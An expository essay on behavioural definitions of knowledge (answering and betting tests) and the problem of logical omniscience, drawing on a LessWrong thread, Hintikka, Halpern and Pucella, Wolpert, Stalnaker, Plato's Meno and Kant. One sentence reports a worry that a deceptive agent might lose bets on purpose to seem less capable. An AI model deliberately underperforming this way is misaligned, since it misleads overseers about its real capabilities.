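# Defining knowledge by answers and bets, and the problem of logical omniscience

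## The definition and the problem it runs into

A behavioural definition of knowledge defines what an agent knows by what it would do if questioned. In its simplest form, an agent knows a fact if it would give the right answer when asked, or if it would bet on the fact at long odds. Attempts to define knowledge precisely soon run into the problem of logical omniscience. Many formal theories imply that every agent knows every logical truth and everything that follows from what it knows, but no person or machine does. For example, the rules of arithmetic fix the product of two large numbers, but nobody seems to know the product until someone multiplies them.

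A compact statement of the behavioural definition appeared in 2021 in the comments on a post on LessWrong, a forum for discussing rationality and artificial intelligence. The post, *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge* by the independent researcher Alex Flint (2021), was about a harder question. Flint imagined a sealed shipping container with animals, plants and computers moving about inside. Someone points to one region of the container and claims that knowledge is accumulating there. Flint asked what would have to be true, "at the level of physics", for the claim to be right, and wanted an answer that did not take "agent" or "computer" as basic notions. The motive was partly practical. If a robot vacuum cleaner had built a detailed model of human psychology, its owner would want to find out before the machine acted on that model.

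Flint tried four definitions and rejected them all. The first defined knowledge as a growing resemblance between a region and its surroundings, as when someone draws a map, but a map in computer memory looks nothing like a coast. The second used mutual information, which measures how many fewer yes-or-no questions it takes to identify the state of one thing once the state of another is given. Flint's counterexample was a rock orbiting the Earth. Light reflected from the planet disturbs the rock at the subatomic scale, so the rock steadily gains mutual information with human affairs, but Flint took it as obvious that this is not knowledge. The third restricted the measure to things with stable digital states, like the ones and zeros of a computer. This ranks a machine that only records everything above a person who forgets the details but can build models and act on them. The fourth counted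 knowledge only where it shapes action. Flint's counterexample was a ship that charts a coastline and sinks before anyone uses the chart. Knowledge seems to have built up on board, even though it shaped no action.

The commenter duck_master replied that mutual information was basically the right definition for knowledge about the world, even when applied to the rock, because an examiner who studied the rock in enough quantum detail could learn about human affairs from it. Another commenter, TAG, asked how knowledge could ever be absent on that view. duck_master instead defined knowledge of abstract facts by answers and bets. The comment supports this switch only with intuition, but there is a good argument for it. Mutual information compares things that could have been otherwise, and the sum of 1 and 1 could not have been. Determining that sum therefore takes no questions, and information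 cannot reduce that number below zero. By this measure, nobody has any knowledge of mathematics.

The proposal in Flint's thread is that a sufficiently agent-like thing knows an abstract fact if it states the fact when someone prompts it "with a suitably phrased question", "and/or" if it would bet on the fact "with very high implied probability". We can call the first criterion the answering test and the second the betting test, since they run into different problems. The "and/or" leaves open whether an agent must pass both tests. For example, a lucky guesser who answers correctly but would bet nothing on the answer passes only the answering test.

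### Odds, and three examples

Both tests apply to propositions. A proposition is what a sentence expresses, something true or false that a person can believe or doubt. "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiß" express the same proposition. Credence is an agent's degree of confidence in a proposition, on a scale from 0 to 1.

An agent's credence can be inferred from the bets it accepts. Suppose an agent accepts odds of *a* to *b* on a claim, so that it loses *a* if the claim is false and wins *b* if the claim is true. If its credence is *p*, its expected gain is *pb* − (1 − *p*)*a*, which is at least zero exactly when *p* is at least *a*/(*a* + *b*). This fraction is the bet's implied probability. Accepting odds of 40 to 1 implies a credence of at least 40/41, or about 97.6%, and accepting odds of 19 to 1 implies at least 95%.

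The commenter worked through three cases in which Omega, an omniscient alien, settles each bet immediately. Without Omega, a bet on an unproved theorem might stay open for centuries.

The easy case is 1 + 1 = 2. If asked for the sum, duck_master would answer "2" and bet on it at odds of about 40 to 1. In the comment, duck_master attributes the remaining 2.4% of doubt to Cromwell's law, which advises against ever holding a credence of exactly 0 or 1, and to the chance that one's mental arithmetic is "having a bad day".

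The next example is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function that governs how the prime numbers are spread. The possible answers were that it is true, false, or independent of ZFC, meaning that the standard axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute it. In 2021 duck_master would have answered "I don't know" and bet as if the probabilities were 70%, 20% and 10%. The commenter called these figures made up, and added that no single outcome deserved an implied probability above 95%. The hypothesis therefore failed both tests for knowledge, which was the right result because nobody knew the answer then. (Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved it in November 2026, as Williams reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026).) The three outcomes overlap, however. If the hypothesis were false, a finite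 calculation could show it, so if the axioms cannot refute it, it must be true. The 70% can therefore only have meant "true and provable". This small slip illustrates the problem of logical omniscience, because the overlap follows from things many mathematicians know but is easy to miss.

The third case causes the problem. When duck_master woke up that day, they didn't know what 384384 × 20201 was, and they later used a calculator to learn that it was 7764941184.

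A mathematical truth is *settled* if the axioms and definitions already fix it, whether or not anyone has worked it out. A settled truth is *computed*, for a given agent, once that agent has worked it out or looked it up. The product had always been settled, and that day it became computed for one more person. Even before then, duck_master had everything needed to work it out, since the task requires only long multiplication. Multiplying 384384 by 20000 gives 7,687,680,000, multiplying it by 201 gives 77,261,184, and the two add up to the answer. The commenter saw that this was a problem for the definition, identified it as the problem of logical omniscience, and recommended Scott Aaronson's essay on it, *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011).

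Both tests require that a known claim be true. Someone willing to stake 40 to win 1 that 57 is prime does not know that 57 is prime, because 57 is 3 × 19. The answering test includes this condition because it requires the right answer. In the betting test, the odds measure only confidence, but duck_master adds the condition by describing the bet as one on a *fact*.

### What the definition has going for it

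An examiner can use these tests without looking inside the agent or having a theory of how it stores what it knows. The examiner can ask a child, a committee and a computer program the same question. The resemblance definition failed because a map may take an unrecognisable form, but these tests avoid that problem because the agent decodes its own map.

The tests also exclude the rock, because it answers no questions and takes no bets, even though light has left traces on it. This is a merit of the tests more than of duck_master's own position, since duck_master applied them only to abstract facts and accepted that the rock knows worldly ones. The commenter reported "basically no intuition whatsoever" about whether a rock could know the Riemann hypothesis, and guessed that it could only if a proof were inscribed on it.

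The definition also gives the right result for Flint's ship. Nobody ever used the chart, but the crew would have said where the headland lay if someone had asked. A definition based on what an agent *would* do can count unused knowledge as knowledge, which a definition based on actual deeds cannot. But relying on what an agent would do also causes considerable trouble later.

Flint agreed that bets are a good measure where they are available, but worried that a deceptive agent might lose money on purpose to seem less capable. In response, duck_master suggested instead that a thing knows a fact if it contains a sufficiently simple representation of it. This loses the main advantage of the definition by bets, because someone now has to look inside the agent. Flint also doubted that simplicity is what makes knowledge usable. Notches on a piece of wood that record the moon's path over many nights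 are a very simple representation, but a textbook of Newtonian mechanics gives its owner far more to act on.

### How the standard model makes everyone omniscient

The usual formal theory of knowledge starts from the idea that information rules out possibilities. A possible world is a complete way things could have been. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) illustrates the theory with Zoe, who wonders whether there is a hen in the yard and whether there is a dog. That makes four possible worlds: both animals, only the hen, only the dog, and neither. In fact there is a hen and no dog. Zoe cannot see the yard, but she has sharp hearing, the hen always clucks, and the dog never barks. She hears the hen, which rules out the two worlds without one. Both remaining worlds contain a hen, so Zoe knows that there is a hen, but only one contains a dog, so she does not know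 whether there is a dog.

In general, an agent knows *p* if and only if *p* is true in every world that the agent cannot rule out. Since no one's information rules out the actual world, whatever an agent knows is true, as it should be. The Finnish philosopher Jaakko Hintikka introduced this way of treating knowledge in his book *Knowledge and Belief* (1962), and logicians, economists and computer scientists still use it. Omniscience follows in four lines:

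1. Suppose that an agent knows *p*, and that *q* follows logically from *p*.
2. By the definition, *p* is true in every world the agent cannot rule out.
3. Since *q* follows from *p*, every world in which *p* is true is a world in which *q* is true.
4. So *q* is true in every world the agent cannot rule out, and the agent knows *q*.

This is closure, the principle that an agent knows everything that follows from what it knows. The definition also implies that every agent knows every theorem of logic, even an agent with no information. A theorem is true in every possible world, so it is true in every world the agent cannot rule out.

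In this model, Zoe cannot fail to notice that *q* follows from *p*. The Stanford Encyclopedia's version of the derivation, which uses rules instead of worlds, shows why. Under one rule, generalization, the agent knows every theorem, so if "*p* implies *q*" is a theorem, the agent knows that *p* implies *q*. Axiom K then states that an agent who knows *p*, and knows that *p* implies *q*, knows *q*. Changing which worlds an agent can tell apart does not avoid this result. Such changes can remove other contested principles, such as the principle that whoever knows something also knows that they know it, but axiom K holds in every model of this type.

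These derivations concern logic in the narrow sense, but they extend to arithmetic if mathematical truths also hold in all possible worlds, as is commonly thought. Zoe would then know that 384384 × 20201 = 7764941184. An agent would know such truths however long they take to write down and however little memory, reasoning ability or time it has, a point that *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience* makes about tautologies. This idealization is harmless for some purposes but defeats the purpose of the model for others. *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, by Halpern and Pucella, gives the example of computer security. The analyst there wants to reason about adversaries who cannot factor a large number, but a logically omniscient adversary would already know the factors.

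Hintikka saw the problem from the start, and Aaronson credits him with naming it. In his 1962 book, he warns against inferring that someone knows *q* merely because *q* follows from something they know, since "the person in question may fail to see that p entails q". His first remedy was to change the vocabulary. He argued that someone who knows the axioms of a theory but denies one of its remote consequences is not irrational, and that the denial should be called "indefensible" rather than "inconsistent". Critics replied that this term still blames people for what is only a limit on their reasoning. The early theory can also be read as an account of what is implicit in a person's knowledge, whether or not the person could bring it out. That may be worth studying, but it is a different subject, since someone who knows the product of two numbers only implicitly cannot tell anybody what it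 is.

Hintikka later put the matter more bluntly in *Impossible Possible Worlds Vindicated* (Hintikka and Hintikka 1989), which calls the assumption of omniscience "obviously mistaken" and grants that it seems a serious objection to the whole possible-worlds treatment. Logicians are still working on the problem. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) describes the task as balancing how far a model idealizes its agents against what those agents can actually work out.

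### Three routes back to omniscience

A behavioural definition does not mention possible worlds, and it seems to correctly imply that duck_master did not know what 384384 × 20201 was on waking, since duck_master could not have stated the product and would not have bet on any particular number. But the problem of logical omniscience can still arise in three ways.

One difficulty is that "would answer" doesn't specify how long a person has or what help they get. duck_master could not have answered in one second, but would probably have produced the right number with a pencil and ten minutes. With unlimited time and paper, anyone able to follow rules could go through all possible proofs one by one and eventually answer every question that the axioms decide. A generous reading of "would" therefore again implies that people know every theorem, while a strict reading may imply that they know only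 what they can answer immediately.

The rules of coherent betting lead to the same problem. To infer an agent's credence from a bet, an observer has to assume that the agent bets sensibly, which usually means that the agent's credences obey the laws of probability. Those laws assign probability 1 to whatever holds in all possible worlds. If that includes mathematical truths, a coherent duck_master would have bet on the correct product at any odds before using the calculator. A coherent duck_master would also have accepted any odds on 1 + 1 = 2. If 40 to 1 was really the limit, the commenter's betting was incoherent even in the easy case.

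The remaining route depends on what makes two facts the same or different. The tests are for checking whether an agent knows a given fact, so they require a rule for when two sentences state the same one. In the possible-worlds model, a proposition is the set of worlds in which it is true. "1 + 1 = 2", "384384 × 20201 = 7764941184" and the Riemann hypothesis are all true in every world. By that rule they express a single proposition, and a child who answers "2" has shown knowledge of it.

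## Knowing as answering correctly when asked

An examiner running the answering test has to decide how to word the question, how long to wait for a reply, what the agent may use (a pencil, a calculator, other people), and whether to count its first answer or its answer after some thought. Of these, duck_master's definition mentions only the wording, which must be suitable.

In the multiplication case, whether duck_master answers correctly depends on these choices, even though what duck_master had in mind on waking is the same in every version. One second was too short to find 384384 × 20201, but ten minutes with a pencil would probably have been enough, perhaps with a second pass to catch a slip. With a calculator it takes about ten seconds, mostly for typing. If asked instead whether the product was 7764941184, duck_master could have quickly noticed that the last digit is right (4 × 1 =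 4) and the size is about right (384384 × 20000 is roughly 7.7 billion), and answered "probably".

This creates a dilemma about whether the agent may calculate before answering. If the examiner allows calculation, duck_master already knew the product and learned nothing from the calculator. If the examiner forbids it, the agent no longer counts as knowing anything that takes a moment's thought. For example, hardly anyone has considered whether 70,614 is even, but most people will say it is as soon as they hear the question, and would be surprised to be told they hadn't known. To answer, they still have to look at the last digit and apply a rule, which is a small calculation.

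### Whether a time limit helps

The obvious compromise is to let the agent calculate for a limited time, say ten seconds. This blocks logical omniscience. If each step of reasoning takes two seconds, the agent can reach conclusions five steps away but not six, so it can know some premises without knowing everything that follows from them. It is harder to find a limit that matches what we mean by knowing.

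One problem with a time limit is that remembering can be slower than calculating. Someone may take a minute to recall the name of a primary school teacher, but a second to double 450. A limit long enough to include slow memories would also include a lot of fast arithmetic. Or suppose that duck_master had worked out the product a year earlier and left it in a notebook in the attic. Fetching the notebook might take longer than doing the multiplication again. Under a time limit, the product would then count as less known than products duck_master has never thought about, even though duck_master has already computed it.

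Agents also differ in speed. A committee that meets once a month cannot answer anything in ten seconds, although people often say that committees know things. A pocket calculator would count as knowing every product of two six-digit numbers, including the vast majority it has never computed. An examiner could adjust the limit to each agent's speed, but would need a way to measure that speed, which may vary from one kind of task to another.

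The notebook and the calculator suggest that time to answer is the wrong quantity to measure if the aim is to separate what an agent has computed from what it has yet to compute. The arbitrariness of the time limit matters less. The word "tall" has no sharp boundary either, but it is still useful, and people agree that it depends on height.

Psychology offers a way to prevent calculation without timing the answers. *Maps of Bounded Rationality* (Kahneman, 2003) distinguishes fast, effortless intuition from slow, deliberate reasoning, such as working out 17 × 258. Effortful tasks disrupt each other, but effortless ones can be combined with other tasks with little interference, so psychologists can detect effort by giving people two tasks at once. An examiner could ask duck_master to keep a string of digits in mind while answering. duck_master would still say that 1 + 1 = 2 but would fail at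 long multiplication.

The two-task method is still behavioural, since it doesn't require examining the agent's internals. But lack of effort is weak evidence that an agent already had the answer. Kahneman gives the example of a master chess player who walks past a game and announces "white mates in three" without slowing down. The master may never have seen that position before, and a weaker player would need several minutes to find the same mate. Practice gradually makes responses come more easily, and Kahneman describes this accessibility as "a continuum, not a dichotomy". So the method measures how easily an answer comes by degree, and someone still has to choose where on the scale knowledge begins.

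An examiner can avoid choosing a single limit by always stating which one applies. For example, duck_master did not know the product within one second, but did know it within ten minutes with a pencil. Such claims are clear and often useful. Someone choosing an encryption key wants to know whether an attacker could find the factors while the secret still matters, so the limit is how long the secret will matter. But the definition then describes many relations between an agent and a fact, one for each limit and set of tools, and doesn't settle which of them is knowledge.

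### One answer, two questions

Even with the time and tools fixed, whether someone can answer correctly can depend heavily on how the question is worded. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who wrote on logical omniscience in the 1990s, gave an example. "Is 43 × 37 equal to 1591?" is an easy question. One quick way to answer it is to rewrite the product as (40 + 3)(40 − 3), which equals 40² − 3², or 1600 − 9. "What are the prime factors of 1591?" is much harder. Someone who tries dividing by the primes in order succeeds only at the twelfth, 37.

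Stalnaker pointed out that the two answers have the same content, even on a fine-grained view of content. With a suitable time limit, an agent can answer the first question but not the second. Stalnaker asked, "Do you know what the prime factors of 1591 are or not?" By the answering test, the agent both does and does not know. The test was supposed to reveal what an agent knows when nobody is asking, but here its result depends on how the question is phrased.

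Saying that an agent knows a fact if at least one wording of the question gets the right answer out of it is far too generous, because the wording can contain the answer. By this standard, anyone with enough patience to multiply two numbers of several hundred digits would know the secret factors behind an encryption key. If someone showed them the factors and asked whether they were right, they could multiply them, compare the result with the key, and correctly say "yes". Requiring the right answer under every wording is too strict, because an agent would then fail on any question in a language it didn't speak.

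The remaining choice is to say that the agent knows the fact under one wording and not under another. That describes the case accurately, but it makes knowledge a relation between an agent, a fact and a question. It also fits poorly with Stalnaker's theory of content, which does not allow for two distinct mathematical truths. A different response is to ask whether the agent has a fast method for a whole family of questions, such as all products or all factorizations, instead of asking about single truths.

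### Socrates and the slave boy

Plato's *Meno*, one of the oldest discussions of mathematical knowledge, contains a leading question. Parikh (2007), in *Sentences, Propositions and Logical Omniscience, or What does Deduction tell us?*, uses the dialogue to introduce the modern problem of logical omniscience. Socrates questions Meno's slave boy, who correctly says that a square with sides of two feet has an area of four square feet. Socrates then asks how long the sides must be to double the area to eight. The boy first says four feet, which gives an area of sixteen, then three, which gives nine, and then admits that he doesn't know.

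Socrates then points to the diagonal of the original square. It cuts that square into two triangles, each with an area of two. Four such triangles make up the square built on the diagonal, so that square has an area of eight. When Socrates asks whether the double square is the square of the diagonal, the boy replies "Certainly". Socrates gets Meno to agree that all the answers came out of the boy's own head, and concludes that the boy had true notions in him before he had knowledge. The dialogue's larger conclusion is that the soul learned everything before birth and that what we call learning is recollection.

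Whether the prompting revealed knowledge or created it depends on what the examiner asks and which tools the examiner allows. The boy fails if he must name the length of the side without help, but he passes if he only has to agree with the right answer after Socrates has led him through the steps. In the second test, Socrates plays the same role as duck_master's calculator, and the boy "knew" the answer all along only in the sense that duck_master "knew" the product. Parikh observes that Socrates's view is also in tension with his method. If the boy already had the belief, deduction was unnecessary, yet Socrates used deduction to bring him to it.

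Parikh's own account avoids the puzzle by describing what the boy would agree to at each stage. When asked "Do you think so?" about a sentence, an agent can choose "Yes", "No" or "Not sure". It endorses the sentence if it chooses "Yes" and denies it if it chooses "No". An agent is *incomplete* if it fails to endorse something that follows from sentences it endorses, and *incoherent* if it denies something that follows from them. At the start the boy was both, because he knew some arithmetic and geometry yet believed that a square of side four had an area of eight. By the end he endorsed a sentence that he had not endorsed before, so on this account deduction changed his beliefs, as it appears to have done.

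Socrates also thinks the boy made progress when he went from a confident wrong answer to "I don't know", and Meno agrees. The plain answering test doesn't detect this progress, because neither reply is right.

A "yes" to a leading question is weak evidence of knowledge. A boy afraid to contradict Socrates would have said "Certainly" to any line Socrates pointed at. A careful examiner would point at some wrong lines too, and credit the boy with knowing the answer only if he rejected them.

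A modern view resembles Socrates's but does not rely on an immortal soul. In *Logical omniscience*, the philosopher Schwarz describes explaining to a ten-year-old daughter why a number is divisible by 3 exactly when its digits add up to a multiple of 3. A two-digit number with digits *a* and *b* equals 10*a* + *b*, or 9*a* + (*a* + *b*). Since 9*a* is divisible by 3, the whole number is divisible by 3 exactly when *a* + *b* is. Schwarz says that the daughter already knew every step, and that the explanation only made explicit "what she knew all along". Similarly, a chess player who blunders into checkmate in two moves knew that the opponent's bishop could go to the fatal square, and would not have found any of the later moves surprising either. Schwarz calls the player's problem "one of access, not ignorance".

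This is partly right, because the player had all the information, and a friend who pointed out the mate would not be reporting any new fact about the board. But the player did not know that the move was a blunder in the sense that matters for choosing a move. The argument that the player "knew all along" also applies to every theorem that has a proof in small, obvious steps, so if it established knowledge in the full sense, it would bring back something close to omniscience. Schwarz makes the more modest proposal that we need a model of how agents store and retrieve information, because people can often put together two or three relevant facts but fail with seven or eight. The answering test cannot supply that model, because its result is the same whether the agent lacked the information or couldn't retrieve it.

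### First answers and considered answers

So far the agents have had trouble because they ran out of time or didn't see a connection. People also give wrong answers to questions they could easily get right. Kahneman reports the results of a puzzle that the psychologist Shane Frederick gave students. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Nearly everyone who tries the puzzle says that "10 cents" came to mind first. But if the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. If the ball costs *x*, the bat costs *x* + 1, so 2*x* + 1 = 1.10 and the ball costs 5 cents.

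Forty-seven of 93 students at Princeton and 164 of 293 at the University of Michigan answered wrongly. Kahneman concludes that those students didn't check their answer before giving it. Whether the students in these groups knew the price of the ball depends on which answer the examiner counts. Almost none of them knew it if the examiner counts the first answer that came to mind, but a little under half did if the examiner counts the answer they gave. The share would presumably have been far higher if the examiner had told everyone to add up the two prices before replying, since university students can easily do that sum.

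Checking the answer takes a few seconds, and the students who went wrong didn't use them, so a longer time limit would not have settled the matter. What an agent *would* answer, given an hour, can differ from what it *could* answer, and a generous time limit leads to omniscience only for agents that use the time well. To credit the students with knowing the price, an examiner has to count what they could have said, and the definition then no longer describes their behaviour. If the examiner counts only what they would say, a student can know the total price and the difference between the prices and still not know the price of the ball. This result is more believable, and the answering test's ability to produce it counts in its favour.

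### Knowledge as the output of an algorithm

Logicians have built the answering test into a formal model called algorithmic knowledge. Joseph Halpern, Yoram Moses and Moshe Vardi introduced it in 1994, and *Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge* (Halpern and Pucella, 2005) gives a slightly more general version. Each agent has a knowledge algorithm that takes as input a sentence φ, the agent's local state, and the state of the world as a whole. The last input lets the algorithm use information from the world, for example through a sensor that measures how far a robot is from a wall. The algorithm must always stop and return "Yes", "No" or "?". The agent *explicitly knows* φ if and only if the algorithm returns "Yes".

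Halpern and Pucella keep the possible-worlds definition alongside this one and call it implicit knowledge. The two notions need not be related, because an algorithm could return "Yes" to everything. They therefore call a knowledge algorithm *sound* if, for every sentence φ, it returns "Yes" only when the agent implicitly knows φ and "No" only when the agent does not. A sound algorithm's definite answers are correct, but it may return "?" for any sentence.

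If mathematical truths hold in every possible world, every agent implicitly knows all of them, so a sound algorithm can never return "No" for a true equation. Before duck_master used a calculator, a sound algorithm for duck_master could only have returned "Yes" or "?" when given "384384 × 20201 = 7764941184". The "?" fits quite well, since duck_master's honest reply was "I don't know".

Closure fails in this model because the algorithm need not draw conclusions. An algorithm might look a sentence up in a stored list, returning "Yes" if the sentence is there and "?" otherwise. Suppose the list contains "it is raining" and "if it is raining, the match is off", but not "the match is off". If the agent implicitly knows both listed sentences, the algorithm is sound, and the agent explicitly knows both. The agent does not explicitly know that the match is off, because the algorithm returns "?"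 for that sentence.

The freedom that blocks omniscience also makes the model very permissive. In *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, Halpern and Pucella review a theorem showing that, for any finite set of sentences, there is an algorithmic knowledge model in which the agent knows exactly those sentences. The proof again uses the stored list, now containing the chosen sentences. The set may contain a sentence together with its negation, or omit every trivial truth. The result also holds for infinite sets if a program can decide what belongs to them. Requiring soundness removes the falsehoods from the list, but still allows any such selection from the truths that the agent implicitly knows.

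The model can represent duck_master knowing that 1 + 1 = 2 but not what 384384 × 20201 was, and it can equally well represent duck_master knowing both. On waking, duck_master could have had an algorithm that only consults memory, which returns "?" for the product, or one that performs long multiplication, which returns "Yes". Both are sound. The dilemma about calculation therefore becomes a choice between algorithms, and the model provides no criterion for making it.

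Parikh makes a related complaint about appeals to computational difficulty. Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If the conjecture is true, some sound formal system has it as an axiom and can prove it in one line. If it is false, some even number is a counterexample, which a finite calculation can verify. For any single question, some procedure gives the right answer at once because it has the answer built in. Difficulty therefore only makes sense for a particular agent with a particular procedure, or for an infinite family of questions.

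Halpern and Pucella accept that anyone who uses the model must explain where the algorithm comes from. Sometimes there is a good explanation. For example, security researchers often assume a standard kind of attacker who can intercept messages, split a combined message into its parts, and decrypt a message given the right key, but cannot otherwise break the encryption. This assumption determines the algorithm, which returns "Yes" to "the attacker has message *m*" exactly when some sequence of the allowed steps leads from the intercepted messages and the initial keys to *m*. An analyst can then work out what the attacker would learn from a new protocol before anyone uses it. The model explains something here because researchers specified the algorithm independently of the facts about what the attacker knows.

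We rarely have such a specification for ordinary people. Halpern and Pucella themselves give the example of Alice, who does not know whether a certain number is prime. She could find out given enough time and energy, but she isn't running any particular algorithm, or at least not one that anybody could easily describe, and duck_master is in the same position. Applying the model to Alice would change the meaning of "Alice knows that the number is prime" to "Alice knows that it is prime as tested by this factorization algorithm".

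Some agents give different answers to the same question on different occasions. Halpern and Pucella cover this case by allowing algorithms that toss coins, with the results of the tosses as a further input. The algorithm then has some probability of returning "Yes", and researchers put the same question to a language model many times to estimate the same kind of probability. These algorithms are sometimes wrong, so they are not sound, and a "Yes" is only evidence that the sentence is true. After a "Yes", the probability that the sentence is true still depends on how likely it was beforehand. Suppose a test returns "Yes" for every prime and for one composite number in a hundred. If a thousand candidates include only one prime, the test will pass that prime and about ten composites, so a number that passes has only about a 9% chance of being prime.

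### Wolpert's inference devices

Under the possible-worlds model, one could define knowledge so that a rock on the moon knows whether it is in sunlight, because its temperature rules out some possibilities. The physicist and computer scientist David Wolpert objects, in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017), that an agent with knowledge can answer questions about what it knows, which a rock cannot do. He builds this requirement into the mathematics and claims that the resulting theory avoids logical omniscience.

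The theory begins with a set *U* of possible histories of the universe. Each history is complete, so it includes the agent's questions to itself and its conclusions. An *inference device* is a pair of functions on *U*. The setup function *X* gives the question that the agent poses in a history, along with the state of any equipment it uses. The conclusion function *Y* gives its answer, which is 1 for "yes" or −1 for "no". Wolpert counts any equipment the agent needs, such as a telescope or a computer, as part of the agent. Because *Y* gives the answer at a particular moment, duck_master's replies after one second and after ten minutes belong to two different devices. Anyone who applies the theory must state the examiner's choices, since the theory leaves them open.

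Let Γ be any quantity that differs between histories, such as the colour of the sky at noon. A device *infers* Γ if, for every possible value γ, it has a setup *x* such that, in every history with that setup, it answers "yes" if Γ equals γ and "no" otherwise. In symbols, for every γ there is an *x* such that, for all *u* in *U*, if *X*(*u*) = *x* then *Y*(*u*) = 1 exactly when Γ(*u*) = γ. One lucky guess is not enough, because the device must be right in every history with that setup. Someone who said "yes" to every colour would also fail, as would a boy who agreed with whatever Socrates pointed at.

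Inference is still a weak condition, as one of Wolpert's examples shows. It has just three histories:

| History | Setup *X* | Answer *Y* | Value of Γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 1 | yes | 1 |
| *b* | 2 | no | 1 |
| *c* | 1 | no | 2 |

Under setup 1, the device correctly answers "Is Γ equal to 1?", with "yes" in history *a* and "no" in history *c*. Setup 2 occurs only in history *b*, where Γ is 1, so the device's "no" correctly answers "Is Γ equal to 2?". The device therefore infers Γ, although it never answers "yes" to the second question, even in the history where Γ is 2. Other devices could infer the colour of the sky just by saying which colours it isn't.

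Wolpert adds conditions to turn inference into what he calls physical knowledge. Let *W* be a set of histories, such as those in which the sky over Greenwich is clear and blue. A device knows that Γ = γ over *W* if someone can assign a setup to each question "Is Γ equal to this value?" so that three things hold:

1. The device answers every one of these questions correctly in all histories with the assigned setup, including histories outside *W*.
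2. The question about γ arises somewhere in *W*, and whenever it does, the device answers "yes".
3. The question about each other value also arises somewhere in *W*, and whenever it does, the device answers "no".

In Wolpert's example, Bob knows that the sky is blue if he would answer "yes" when he asks himself whether it is blue, and "no" when he asks whether it is green or red. His way of asking must also be one that would have given correct answers if the sky had been a different color. Wolpert requires this because Bob cannot tell in advance which kind of history he is in.

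No device can infer everything. Suppose Γ is the device's own answer, and the question is "Is your answer to this question 'no'?" If the device answers "yes", its answer isn't "no", so it is wrong. If it answers "no", the correct answer is "yes", so it is wrong again. Wolpert applies this to Laplace's demon, an imagined intellect that predicts the whole future from the present state of the universe. Even in a deterministic universe, an intellect that is part of the universe could not reliably predict all of it. This rules out omniscience about the physical world, but logical omniscience is a separate matter because it concerns what follows from what an agent already knows.

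Wolpert illustrates logical omniscience with prime numbers. Someone multiplies two huge primes and honestly tells an agent the product. The product determines the primes, so in the possible-worlds model the agent must know them too, whether or not it has a computer. Wolpert calls this absurd and says that in the new theory an agent can know *A*, and know that *A* implies *B*, without knowing *B*.

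Wolpert uses the example of a thermometer to show that closure fails. Suppose one setup of the thermometer checks whether the temperature is exactly ten degrees Celsius. At ten degrees it answers "yes", and the thermometer can know that the temperature is ten. But the same setup cannot check whether the temperature is above freezing, because it answers "no" at both five degrees and minus five. If the thermometer has no other suitable setup, Wolpert is right that closure fails, since the thermometer does not know that the temperature is above freezing even though this follows from its being ten degrees.

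The step from "ten degrees" to "above freezing" needs hardly any thought, and Wolpert grants that "you and I" would take it at once. The thermometer falls short because it could not have answered the freezing question at other temperatures, not because it lacks computing power. For the same reason, a device can know that two things are both true without knowing the first of them. Wolpert admits that physical knowledge differs from the ordinary meaning of the word, and suggests a weaker version that drops the requirement that the "no" answers be right outside *W*.

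Wolpert's definition gives a worse result for prime numbers. Suppose that in each history someone picks two primes and reports their product. If *N* is the product of the primes *p* and *q*, no other pair of primes has that product, so the product is *N* in exactly those histories in which the primes are *p* and *q*. The definition depends only on the value a quantity has in each history, so any setup that correctly answers "Is the product *N*?" also meets the formal condition for "Are the primes *p* and *q*?". An agent therefore physically knows the product if and only if it physically knows the factors, which is the result that Wolpert called absurd. The cause is a feature that Wolpert notes: a device gets credit for a correct answer even if we would associate its setup with some other question. One could require the setup to match the question as worded, but one would then have to explain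 when two wordings express the same question.

In Wolpert's theory, knowledge is not closed under one-way implication, so an agent can know a fact without knowing some easy consequences of it. But the agent still knows everything equivalent to that fact, including conclusions that are very hard to reach.

Wolpert's theory does not cover fixed mathematical truths such as the value of 384384 × 20201, because it requires every quantity to take at least two values across the histories and this product takes only one. He acknowledges that covering such cases would mean weakening the definition, but the obvious way of doing so would count too much as knowledge. If Γ has the same value in every history, the correct answer to "Does Γ have this value?" is always "yes", so any device with at least one setup that guarantees a "yes" would infer Γ. A child who reliably says "yes" when asked whether 1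 + 1 = 2 would then know the product and every other mathematical truth.

Wolpert does not claim to have solved this part of the problem. He says he designed physical knowledge for physical reality, not for mathematical systems, and suggests that future work might treat strings of symbols as the histories and a theorem-proving program as the device. Another possibility is that mathematical ignorance involves ignorance of something contingent, namely what a given sentence expresses. Soysal's *A Metalinguistic and Computational Approach to the Problem of Mathematical Omniscience* proposes this in combination with a computational model of belief.

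An examiner can also make the product vary by drawing two six-digit numbers at random and showing them to the agent. The product then differs from one history to the next, and a device that infers it has to answer correctly whichever numbers come up. On waking, duck_master would have come close to passing this test with a pencil, failing only through arithmetic slips. Passing would show that duck_master could multiply, which duck_master never doubted, but not whether duck_master already knew what 384384 × 20201 was.

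## Knowing as being willing to bet heavily

In the betting test, the examiner states a claim, offers odds and sees whether the agent accepts. The agent has to risk something on an answer but doesn't have to produce one. Philosophers used bets to measure conviction long before duck_master did.

### From Kant's ducats to Ramsey's odds

Immanuel Kant, in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), called betting the "usual touchstone" of whether people firmly believe what they assert. He observed that people often state their views as if they could not be wrong, and that the offer of a bet unsettles them. Someone may gladly bet one ducat on an opinion but realize, when the stake rises to ten, that the opinion may well be mistaken. Kant thought that if we imagined staking the happiness of our whole lives, we would find that our belief "does not reach so far". He concluded that this kind of belief always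 comes in degrees.

Kant used bets to test belief, which he distinguished from knowledge. He said he would bet everything he had that at least one of the planets we can see is inhabited, if there were any way to settle the question, and he called this a strong belief. Merle (2025), in *Kant's wager?*, points out that refusing a bet shows that a belief isn't firm, but accepting one doesn't prove that it is. duck_master's definition works only if accepting a bet does show firm belief, because it counts any true claim the agent would bet on as knowledge.

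Kant would not have used the test on 384384 × 20201. Just before the passage about ducats, he says it is "absurd to have an opinion in pure mathematics", where we must either know or make no judgement. By that rule, duck_master should not have given the Riemann hypothesis a 70% probability, or any other.

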